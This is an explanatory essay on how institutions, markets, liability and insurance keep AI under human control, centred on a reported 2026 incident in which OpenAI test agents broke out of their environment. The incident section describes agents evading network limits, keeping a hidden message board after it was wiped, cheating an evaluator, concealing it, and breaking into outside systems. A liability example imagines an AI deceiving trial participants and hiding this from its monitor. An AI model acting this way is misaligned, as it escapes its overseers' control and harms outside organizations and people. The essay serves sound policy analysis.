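# Institutions and markets for keeping AI under human control

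## What human control over AI means

Human control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can understand, direct, stop and correct what an AI system does, in time to matter, and that someone is responsible for the result. Part of this is engineering, which provides ways to confine a system, monitor it and shut it down. The rest depends on the people and organizations around the system. A company decides who may halt a test, a legislature decides what the company must disclose, courts decide who pays for damage, customers decide what to buy, and insurers decide what to cover. Much of the current argument about these arrangements is about an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI systems under test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into other organizations' computers.

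### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons and the protection of civilians, brought it into use in 2013 in a paper on UK government policy that asked for such control over each individual attack. Few people would defend a weapon with no human control at all, but a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is nominally in control. Article 36 used the word "meaningful" to set a standard that this soldier would fail.

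*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. It adapts both from the literature on free will, where John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people control an action when the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and they have made that mechanism their own. Tracking, the counterpart of responsiveness to reasons, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Tracing, the counterpart of ownership, requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognizes that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

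A bank that uses software to screen loan applications wants to lend to people who will repay, and it must not turn anyone down for their ethnicity. Suppose the software has learned from old loans to mark down applicants from certain neighborhoods where a minority lives. Even if it predicted defaults quite accurately, it would fail on tracking, because the bank's reason not to discriminate has no effect on what the software does. The software would also fail if it kept scoring people by last year's job market after the town's main employer had closed.

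Tracing tends to fail in a more familiar way, when many people have a hand in a decision but nobody both understands it and answers for it. Suppose a rejected loan applicant asks why. The loan officer points to the score, the bank points to the vendor, the vendor replies that the bank chose the cutoff, and the analyst who knew how the pieces fitted together has left. This could happen even if the software tracked the bank's reasons perfectly well. Equally, a competent manager could take responsibility for software that discriminates in a way nobody has noticed yet.

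Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision, whereas the more common terms classify systems by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. A human is in the loop when the system cannot act until someone approves, as when software recommends and a loan officer decides. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while someone watches and can step in, as when software accepts and rejects applicants but the officer can reverse a decision or suspend the system. A human is out of the loop when nobody watches, or nobody could step in before the decision takes effect. These terms describe only a person's role in the process. An officer who signs off four hundred recommendations a day is in the loop, but it would be odd to say she has control. Lawmakers still often require a human in or on the loop, probably because it is easier to require a person's presence than to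 require that software respond to reasons in the right way. The best-known example is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

### Who can use the switch

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control from institutional control. Technical control is whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. A bank that can switch off its loan software may still lack any of these four. A branch manager may see the complaints but not the pattern across branches (information). A compliance officer may see the pattern but be able only to write a memo (authority). The head of lending may be able to suspend the software but have a bonus that depends on loan volume (independence). If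 the default figures arrive eighteen months late, even someone with the other three can act only after the damage is done (time).

Institutional control depends on technical control, since authority to stop a system is of little use if nobody can stop it. Technical control doesn't depend on institutional control in the same way, because a system can have a perfect off switch that nobody uses. Rosenbacke and colleagues include accountability for *failing* to intervene, which most definitions leave out, and note that when a decision is irreversible, control is possible only beforehand. They argue more broadly that organizations give control away one delegation at a time, until nobody is well placed to refuse. In their account of the AI industry, companies build the systems and make the decisions, outside evaluators can inspect and warn but not stop them, and governments can regulate only within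 their own borders. People dispute this diagnosis, but the distinction between institutional and technical control holds whether or not the diagnosis is right.

A quite different starting point is to ask what people want control *for*. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on the subject rarely define control before warning of its loss. Their own definition is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, which are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. They shorten this to "setting and getting of goals", and hold that whoever is in control, whether a person, a company or a country, needs four things:

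- The ability to set goals and keep resetting them. A bank that can no longer agree on whom it wants to lend to has lost something before any software runs.
- A working control loop, made up of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do, and intervening. Late default figures are a failure of sensing.
- Requisite variety, a term from cybernetics for having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Three reviewers facing ten thousand unusual applications do not have it, however good they are.
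- Sufficient alignment of goals between the parts and the whole, and among the parts. A sales team that earns commission on every loan will pull against a risk department that has to live with the defaults.

This account concerns people's ability to get what they care about, whereas most of the literature uses "losing control" to mean losing control *of the AI*. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who has a splendid harvest but stays hungry because they cannot cook. On their view, people could lose the ability to get what they care about even if their software obeyed every instruction, and could keep it without directly controlling every system around them. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Disruption is enough, and systems far short of superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities) can cause it. The slow erosion that some researchers call gradual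 disempowerment would therefore count as loss of control even if every off switch still worked.

If control means getting what one sets out to get, then a firm that keeps missing its targets has lost some control, which gives a regulator little to act on. Chin and colleagues partly address this problem by making control relative to who holds it and at what level, so that someone can lose a minor operational goal without losing the larger goal it served. Their definition helps people notice when stopping a system is still possible but would do too much harm, though the narrower question of who can stop a given system is more useful for writing a law or a contract.

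### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI is a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models. In mid-2026 it was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools and little supervision. Their test environment was meant to keep them off the open internet, but some got out. According to the summary page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, agents in OpenAI's training and evaluations between May and July got around limits on their network access, passed messages between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart, cheated an evaluator and tried to conceal it, and broke into some systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.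 No human directed the individual steps. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that the agents were trying to get a better score and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test.

People at OpenAI saw parts of this well before the break-in. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) report that in late May an internal team observed an agent using an unsanctioned message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On June 27 another team, following up an automated security flag, found activity connected to the board and to the test. On July 5 an outage on the board triggered a security incident. The intrusion into Hugging Face came on July 11, and OpenAI took about another week to work out what was happening. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing the UN panel's brief, report that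 at one point in these months OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents were using and wiped their board, but the agents had a new board within days of the evaluations restarting.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself, reported it to the local police before it knew the source, and told the public on July 16. OpenAI announced on July 21 that the agents were its own, though no law required it to. Booth notes that California and New York require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents only when they put more than 50 people at risk of death or serious injury, or threaten more than $1 billion in property damage, and the immediate consequences here were far below those thresholds.

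A fuller account came on August 26, when OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI systems, released an outside investigation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, where earlier accounts had suggested one or two, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased model, which OpenAI has since deactivated.

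These numbers should be read with caution. OpenAI chose the investigators and decided what they could see. The three investigators had six days and could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, so they could not review what the agents did in May. They never had access to the unreleased model, and they had so much material that they used another OpenAI model, which had itself taken part, to do much of the reading. Jackson and Ford credit the company for inviting anyone at all, but think it absurd that the company got to decide whether to do so.

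Hugging Face was not the only outside organization involved. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a public-facing portal for Medicare statistics on June 18. The portal held aggregate data, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) also lists contacts with US government websites, which OpenAI announced on September 25, a day before it said it was pausing the training of its most advanced models. Its competitor Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure and found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

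OpenAI's technical control was real but incomplete. Staff could wipe a board, rebuild a service and in the end shut down the model. The most obvious gap in its institutional control was that each team had only a fragment of the information. By the panel's account, the engineers who saw unauthorized traffic in May did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default. Stop authority, the recognized power of a named person or body to halt training, deployment or a running system, does little good in such a case, because nobody will use it to stop a problem they have not recognized.

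### What the UN panel concluded

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, devoted its first thematic brief, dated September 21, 2026, to the incident. The accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses "loss of control" to mean any situation where people cannot count on being able to steer, constrain or halt an autonomous AI system. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, named three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together in a real system.

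The panel's main, fairly modest conclusion is that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can keep control of more capable agents, which may be harder to monitor and better at hiding what they do. The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it reviews practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power as options without recommending any. It also notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. The press release goes further with its claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a strong claim to base on one incident that people stopped, even with the wider research that the panel cites.

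Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the UN panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a failure of the model, and so turned a matter for ordinary corporate liability into a technical mystery. This is partly unfair, since the panel names overlooked cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson. But it calls the training of the agents the graver concern, and OpenAI has moved toward the same view. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company writes that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue and later as the work of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The two readings are compatible, since agents did things that nobody had asked for and a company with several warnings took weeks to connect them. But they point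 toward different remedies, because courts and insurers have dealt with careless security for years, while goals that emerge in training may call for someone with the power to stop the training.

The proposals for supplying what was missing draw on six levers:

- Market demand: buyers and investors favor systems they can depend on, and developers lose money on the others.
- Liability: developers pay for the harm their systems do, and insurers charge them according to the risk.
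- Verification: outside specialists check a developer's systems and have enough access to find what the developer missed.
- Oversight duties: the law requires a person to watch a system's output, with the power to reject it or stop the system.
- State powers: a government tests models and can block their training or release.
- Limits on pace: developers or governments slow the growth of capabilities so that checking can keep up.

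## The case that markets and existing institutions are enough

The best-known argument for relying mainly on market demand comes from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, treats AI as a tool, like electricity or the internet, that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect demand for dependable products to provide most of that control, and they want ordinary safety regulation, like that for medical devices and aircraft, to cover what markets miss.

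The word "normal" has caused some confusion. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how the word could apply to machines with near-human abilities. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that they never meant "mundane" or "predictable", and that the title would ideally have been "AI as Technology". Their thesis is about how AI comes to affect the world and how many people get a say in that process.

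### From methods to adoption

People often use "AI progress" to mean three things. Methods are the techniques and models. Applications are the products companies build with them. Adoption is people and organizations changing how they work to use those products. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example: one company creates a new language model, another uses it to power a better legal research tool, and someone then has to persuade law firms to adopt it.

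Only the first of these can happen as fast as laboratory research. After Edison opened his first central power station, electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines to benefit much from it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so little that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours.

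Adoption tends to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor had noticed the problem. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration make them more so. Narayanan and Kapoor found that most software for predicting people's behavior in high-stakes decisions, such as criminal sentencing or child protection, still uses decades-old statistical techniques.

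### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. The usual fear is that AI systems will gain power as they become more capable, and eventually have enough to escape control. Many safety researchers assume that nobody can prevent capability from leading to power, so they try to ensure that powerful systems have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can stop it from turning into power.

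Their reason is that a system usually gets power because somebody grants it. Even an agent that is good at managing money cannot move any until someone gives it access to an account, and most owners would first want to see how it handled small sums. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might break traffic laws or steal, and the owner would shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone trusted it with something important. Many of the limits on a system's power, such as financial controls and safety rules, are also outside the system, so it couldn't remove them just by improving its own design.

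Narayanan and Kapoor predict that maintaining these limits will become a growing share of human work, much as factory work shifted from manual labor to running and monitoring machines. People would specify what they want from AI systems, audit them, watch for odd behavior and deal with exceptions. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it extreme to require human approval for every decision, because either people approve decisions without checking them or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer monitoring that alerts a person when something looks wrong, circuit breakers that halt a system automatically, actions that people can reverse, and "least privilege", the security principle of giving a system only the access its task requires.

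All this costs money, but the essay argues that companies have a commercial reason to spend it: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense."

### Reliability over many steps

That answer depends on what Narayanan and Kapoor call the capability-reliability gap, the difference between what a system can do at its best and what it does dependably. AlphaZero, an AI system for board games, learned to beat every human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because they practiced on roads, and each round had to be safe enough to allow the next.

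Simple arithmetic shows why the gap matters so much for agents. Suppose a firm buys an agent to process invoices, a job takes 100 steps, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent and any mistake spoils the job, the chance of a correct result is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

If a job takes 100 steps and any mistake spoils the result, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would fail at nearly two jobs out of three. At 99.9% per step, it would complete about 90% of jobs correctly, and to reach 99% it would need to get 99.99% of steps right.

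By the same arithmetic, control gives a vendor a much better product to sell. If a checker, whether a person or another program, catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the 99% agent performs like a 99.9% agent, and the share of jobs done properly rises from 37% to 90%.

Real mistakes are not independent, though, and they don't all spoil the job. Agents often notice a failed step and try again, so 37% is too pessimistic. Mistakes also cluster. An agent could fail at every step of one job in a hundred and at no step of the others, and it would then average 99% per step and complete 99% of jobs. The firm would probably be pleased with that, and might take months to find out that the agent always fails on, say, invoices in a foreign currency. Every other firm that used the same model would have the same problem, possibly on the same day. The formula also gives a misspelled name the same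 weight as a large payment to the wrong account.

A more serious problem is that the formula treats every failure as an accidental mistake. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were competently pursuing a better score. An agent that cheats when unobserved could seem more reliable to a buyer who sees only finished jobs. Poor control makes a product worse when it causes mistakes, but a buyer may not notice it when the agent succeeds by means the buyer would have forbidden.

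### When market discipline works

Lost sales will push the vendor to fix its invoice agent only if four conditions hold. The firm has to be able to observe how reliable the agent is, preferably before it signs a contract. The harm has to fall on the firm or the vendor, since neither gains much from preventing losses that only strangers suffer. Failures have to come early and be small enough that people can absorb the losses and learn from them. And people have to be able to tell who was at fault. An invoice agent meets all four conditions fairly well. Suppliers complain within weeks, the firm loses its own money, most invoices are small, and a log shows what the agent did.

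Self-driving cars are the essay's main example of the market working. As Narayanan and Kapoor described the industry in April 2025, Waymo was ahead, with a reputation for caution and the best safety record. Cruise had expanded more aggressively, had worse safety results and was about to shut down. Uber had been forced to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax. Tesla, which critics accuse of testing on its customers, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and it was not yet clear how it would fare. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety partly explains these outcomes. This is plausible because crashes are visible and people quickly learn which company's car was involved, though four companies are not much evidence.

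It is less clear that the *market* did this. A pedestrian hit by a car is usually neither its maker nor its buyer, so the injury is an externality, a harm to someone outside the sale. Narayanan and Kapoor call the role of regulation "small but helpful", but they also say that losing its license was a big part of why Cruise fell behind. Without a regulator able to revoke its license, Cruise might have kept driving.

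In social media, by contrast, revenue did not follow social benefit, and regulators were slow to act. Many people blame recommendation algorithms, a kind of AI, for social harms, but it is very hard to show that a particular feed caused a particular harm, and researchers still disagree. TikTok's success pressured its rivals to rely more on recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor add that society has had over a century to develop expectations about transport safety, and that in the early decades of the car people didn't consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

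The essay also acknowledges that markets have often failed. Companies in the garment, meatpacking, steamboat, mining and early aviation industries competed by cutting corners on safety, because customers and workers couldn't easily judge it and someone else bore the cost. This ended when regulation made the companies bear the cost themselves. The essay also identifies cases where its optimism might not hold. One is a company so large, and able to do so much harm, that its eventual bankruptcy would be little comfort, for instance if its agent ran on almost every consumer device and wiped people's data. The argument doesn't cover military AI.

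### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a different market argument that depends less on buyers noticing failures. In the "race to the top", a company adopts a safer practice, people reward it, and its rivals copy the practice to stop losing out. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media, and compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

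Anthropic's safety framework is the usual example. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reported that the company pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards, partly in the hope that competitors would make similar commitments, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. Safety may also help with sales. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credits it with helping the company win over big business.

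It is hard to tell how much of this Anthropic caused. *Two Anthropics*, a post on a personal blog, points out that large developers facing similar regulatory pressure might have arrived at similar frameworks anyway. Amodei's evidence is mostly what he has seen as head of Anthropic, the company this account makes look good. The mechanism also seems likely to work best for practices that are visible and require little sacrifice. A rival can publish a framework in a few months, but it would be much more reluctant to delay its best model because a competitor had done so.

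Developers can also be slow to copy each other's safety practices. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic. The post accepts that competition pushes developers to be safer, but argues that this does not ensure that none of them acts unsafely. High standards at the most careful developer matter little if the least careful one causes the worst accident.

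Amodei still defends the race to the top, but he doesn't claim it is enough. He says that commercial competition also drives a real race to the bottom, and that the strategy has a built-in tension because a company influences other companies more when it leads the field, but leading also speeds everyone up. With AI surpassing people in one area after another, he now also wants a slowdown and legislation.

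### What changed after the 2026 incidents

The break-in at Hugging Face fitted poorly with the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 guide had summarized the thesis as a causal chain in which AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. OpenAI hadn't deployed these agents, so no customer could respond to their behavior by switching to another company. Nobody had given the agents access to Hugging Face's systems after a successful smaller trial. The harm fell on an outside company. The failure fitted the theory well only in that it came early and did limited damage.

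Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they paid too little attention to risks that arise during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also concede that they underplayed the "jaggedness" of AI, meaning how uneven its abilities are across tasks, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve in a field like hacking.

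Market discipline works through buyers, and a model has no buyers during development, so the theory needs another source of pressure at that stage. To provide it, Kapoor and Narayanan want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how AI companies run themselves, which they describe as a key way to pace frontier AI development. In addition, they call for more research on controlling agents and for turning known techniques into easy-to-use tools. They think a small increase in funding would do more good there than in alignment, which tries to give a model the right aims.

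They still hold what they call the continuity hypothesis, that dangerous behavior will become apparent while it is still fairly harmless. The rogue agents of 2026 were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public reaction was fierce. This describes the known cases fairly, but agents that hid their traces well would not be among them, so we can't learn much from known incidents about how often that happens.

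Kapoor and Narayanan also say that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, although more capable agents will need better ones. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, goes further and blames the year's testing failures on faulty test environments, which years-old security standards would have prevented. That is reassuring about AI, since it means the agents could have been stopped, but less so about markets. If a leading developer skipped well-known precautions, competition for customers had not given it enough reason to take them.

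### Speed, direction and existing law

A common objection is that the essay infers too much from slow adoption. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that its reasoning jumps from "impacts arrive gradually" to AI being continuous with past technologies, and then to AI being normal. A technology could spread slowly and still be unlike anything before it, and could still require technical breakthroughs to control. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that they also relied on limits to AI's power that lie outside the system. The 2026 incidents weaken this reply somewhat, because some of those limits were software that the agents could get around. The original essay also said that control required no breakthroughs, whereas the revision says that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem.

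The philosopher Dan Williams is broadly sympathetic to the skeptics and counts Narayanan among the responsible ones. But in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) argues that their best arguments show only that superintelligence will arrive more slowly and be less dramatic than its prophets expect. He writes that the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete on half their attempts has doubled every three to four months since 2024, and that a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

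Narayanan and Kapoor could accept nearly all of this, since they never claimed that capability would stop growing. Their case depends on institutions having time to adapt, so rapid progress would weaken it. Completing a task half the time is a low standard for a product, and by the simple formula above, an agent that completes a 69-step job half the time would reach 99% reliability only on a single step. But closing that gap takes only about six doublings of task length, or roughly two years at the recent pace, if the trend lasts and holds for other kinds of work. AI companies are also the first users of their own models, and they adopt them without a hospital's caution or a medical regulator's oversight.

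The 2025 guide said that the thesis would hold even if AI began to improve its own capabilities. Narayanan seems to have become more careful since then. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that the thesis holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He takes this possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it.

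In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against stronger government measures as a precaution in case the theory is wrong, because such measures carry risks of their own. Limiting powerful AI to a few licensed companies would concentrate power, leave everyone exposed to the same flaws, and deprive defenders of tools that determined attackers would get anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer "resilience", which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Some of the measures they list, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, would help whether or not the theory is right. Others, such as encouraging companies to release open models, would make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever appeared. They acknowledge this, and recommend proceeding cautiously while being ready to change course.

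Others who favor existing institutions put more weight on the courts. According to The Observation Deck's *Fool's Expertise* (2026), Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, hold that existing law, such as product liability, can make AI developers answer for harm. Courts have begun to apply it. Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) describes a case in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defense that users can check the answers themselves.

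The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees that companies should pay for the damage they do. But in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) objects to some libertarians treating this as an argument *against* regulation, since somebody still has to decide how the law applies to AI. Kapoor and Narayanan don't make that mistake. They ask policymakers to clarify liability, and the original essay warned that liability has important limits, including the difficulty of proving what caused a harm. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan (2026) has a deeper worry, that society depends heavily on frontier developers to discover the risks of their own models. A developer that expects to pay for any danger it knew about may prefer not to search thoroughly.

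## The case for liability and insurance

Kapoor and Narayanan want clearer liability as one of several measures, while Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would base most AI policy on it. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) argues that the core problem with frontier AI is an externality, because much of the risk from training and deploying it falls on people other than the developer. If developers had to pay for the harm, they would have a reason to control their systems, and officials would not need to tell them how.

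Suppose a regulator orders every developer to hire fifty people to read its agents' logs. If a developer finds a program that catches more problems for less money, it must still hire the fifty people. If it instead had to pay for the damage its agents caused, it would buy the program and keep looking for something better. Weil thinks this matters a great deal in AI, because companies know their own models better than an agency does and because a rule can only require precautions that somebody has already invented. He prefers liability to a tax on risk because nobody can measure the risk of an AI model, whereas people can often trace harm to a particular system once it has happened. Taxes are the usual remedy for greenhouse gases, where a ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it.

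### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Tort law lets people sue for harm that others do to them, even if the two sides never had a contract. Its ordinary standard is negligence, under which someone pays only if they failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand put this into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A person owes a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm times the loss:

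B < P × L

For a precaution that reduces a risk without removing it, P is the reduction in probability. Suppose a developer could seal off its test environment for $2 million, and this would cut the chance of a $100 million break-in by five percentage points. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $5 million, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent.

Courts seldom make this calculation. They more often ask what a reasonable company in the same business would have done, which tends to mean taking the precautions that are already standard. Weil considers this a serious weakness, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, and a developer could take every standard precaution and still run a large risk. Victims also have to prove carelessness, which the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on risks from AI, calls an impossible burden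 when a few companies hold the design and training records.

Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm must pay for it even if they took reasonable precautions. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of a neighbor whose pet tiger bites off your hand and a company whose blasting showers you with rubble. Both are strictly liable because the law treats keeping tigers and using dynamite as abnormally dangerous. Weil wants the same rule for frontier AI. The developer would then do Hand's sum itself, since it pays for the harm either way, and a jury would not have to decide how a careful company trains a neural network. Strict liability also partly addresses Ramakrishnan's worry that developers will avoid looking for dangers, because ignorance would no longer be a defense.

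Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung fear that strict liability would hold back a technology whose benefits go partly to people other than its developers. Weil replies that governments can subsidize those benefits directly, and that excusing developers from paying damages is a poorly targeted subsidy. This seems right in principle, though it assumes that governments would provide the subsidies.

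Product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by a defect in their product, which can be a production fault, a dangerous design or a missing warning. The victim usually has to prove the defect but not that anyone was careless. Proving a defect is fairly easy with a faulty ladder but harder with a chatbot, because it is less clear what the chatbot should have done. American courts also often judge a design by asking whether there was a reasonable safer one, which involves many of the same questions as deciding whether the manufacturer was careless.

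### When the harm is larger than the company

All three rules assume that the company can pay. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion harm by 0.1 percentage points. The expected saving is

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

and by Hand's test the developer plainly owes the precaution. But suppose the developer has assets of $20 billion and is strictly liable. If the harm occurs, it loses those assets and no more, so the precaution saves its owners only

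0.001 × $20 billion = $20 million

and they skip it. This is the judgment-proof problem. The owners needn't be reckless or misjudge the risk. They would pay for the precaution only if they had more than $50 billion to lose.

A negligence rule can work better here. A careful company owes nothing under it, so taking the precaution removes all of its liability. If the yearly chance of disaster was 0.3% without the precaution, the company would spend $50 million to avoid an expected loss of $60 million. But this works only if the company expects a court to know about the precaution and to rule that the company had a duty to take it, which is least likely when the technology is new.

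*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines which AI developers could survive a $20 billion judgment, chosen because it is about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could pay. Small developers such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. The survival of OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on whether investors put in more money after a disaster or tried to get out. These assessments use finances from mid-2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have grown enormously since. None of the companies examined could have paid in full for a trillion-dollar harm.

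### Damages for near misses

Weil argues that if nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe, courts should charge developers earlier, when a smaller failure reveals the risk of one. They would do this through punitive damages, which developers would pay on top of compensation for the harm that failure caused.

He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its overseers and from another AI system set to monitor it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

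0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

Such an award is far outside current American practice. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil accepts that plaintiffs could rarely prove either in an AI case. He thinks state courts or legislatures could drop that requirement. The size of the award may be harder to defend. Under Weil's figures, punitive damages would be 200 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple would satisfy due process.

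The award also depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows how to estimate. If the jury believed an expert who put it at 0.02%, the punitive damages would fall to $200 million, and at 2% they would rise to $20 billion. The Hugging Face break-in is a very good real example of a near miss, yet the UN panel that studied it gave no probability for a severe loss of control. Weil answers that every policy on AI risk rests on some such estimate, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make one because it has seen how the system failed. That is a reasonable reply, but a jury has to state a figure, while a regulator can require a cheap and sensible precaution without settling on one.

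The scheme also depends on how often near misses happen. An award of $2 billion makes the developer take the full risk into account beforehand only if a near miss is certain to occur and reach court. If only one such deployment in ten led to an award, the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect. That is everything the company in the earlier example owns, so the judgment-proof problem returns. Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if warning shots are unlikely.

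Developers might also learn to prevent the warning shots but leave the underlying danger in place. The maker of the clinical-trial system could stop it from recruiting patients without reducing its readiness to deceive. In comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this and proposes giving heavy weight to how closely the risk of the smaller failure is correlated with the risk of catastrophe, so that the largest awards follow failures whose prevention would also have made a catastrophe less likely. This is the right thing to measure, but the jury would have to estimate a second number at least as obscure as the first.

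### What insurers could demand

Compulsory insurance would make an insurer assess possible losses before they happen. Weil wants developers to carry more liability insurance the more dangerous their models' capabilities are. A developer could not deploy a system unless it could get affordable coverage or raise enough capital from investors to stand in for insurance. This would give insurers something close to the power to block deployment. It also partly answers the complaint that courts act only after the harm, since the developer would pay for risk through its premium from the first day.

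Insurers can change what a customer does by charging more for a riskier operation, leaving the customer to pay the first part of any loss, inspecting the premises, and refusing to cover anyone who doesn't follow certain practices. They can also refuse a claim if the customer broke the terms. A cautious insurer could have made it a condition of OpenAI's cover that someone monitor its test systems by default, which according to Booth's source nobody did. This assumes the duty to insure begins with testing. In Weil's version it begins only at deployment, so it would not have applied to the Hugging Face incident.

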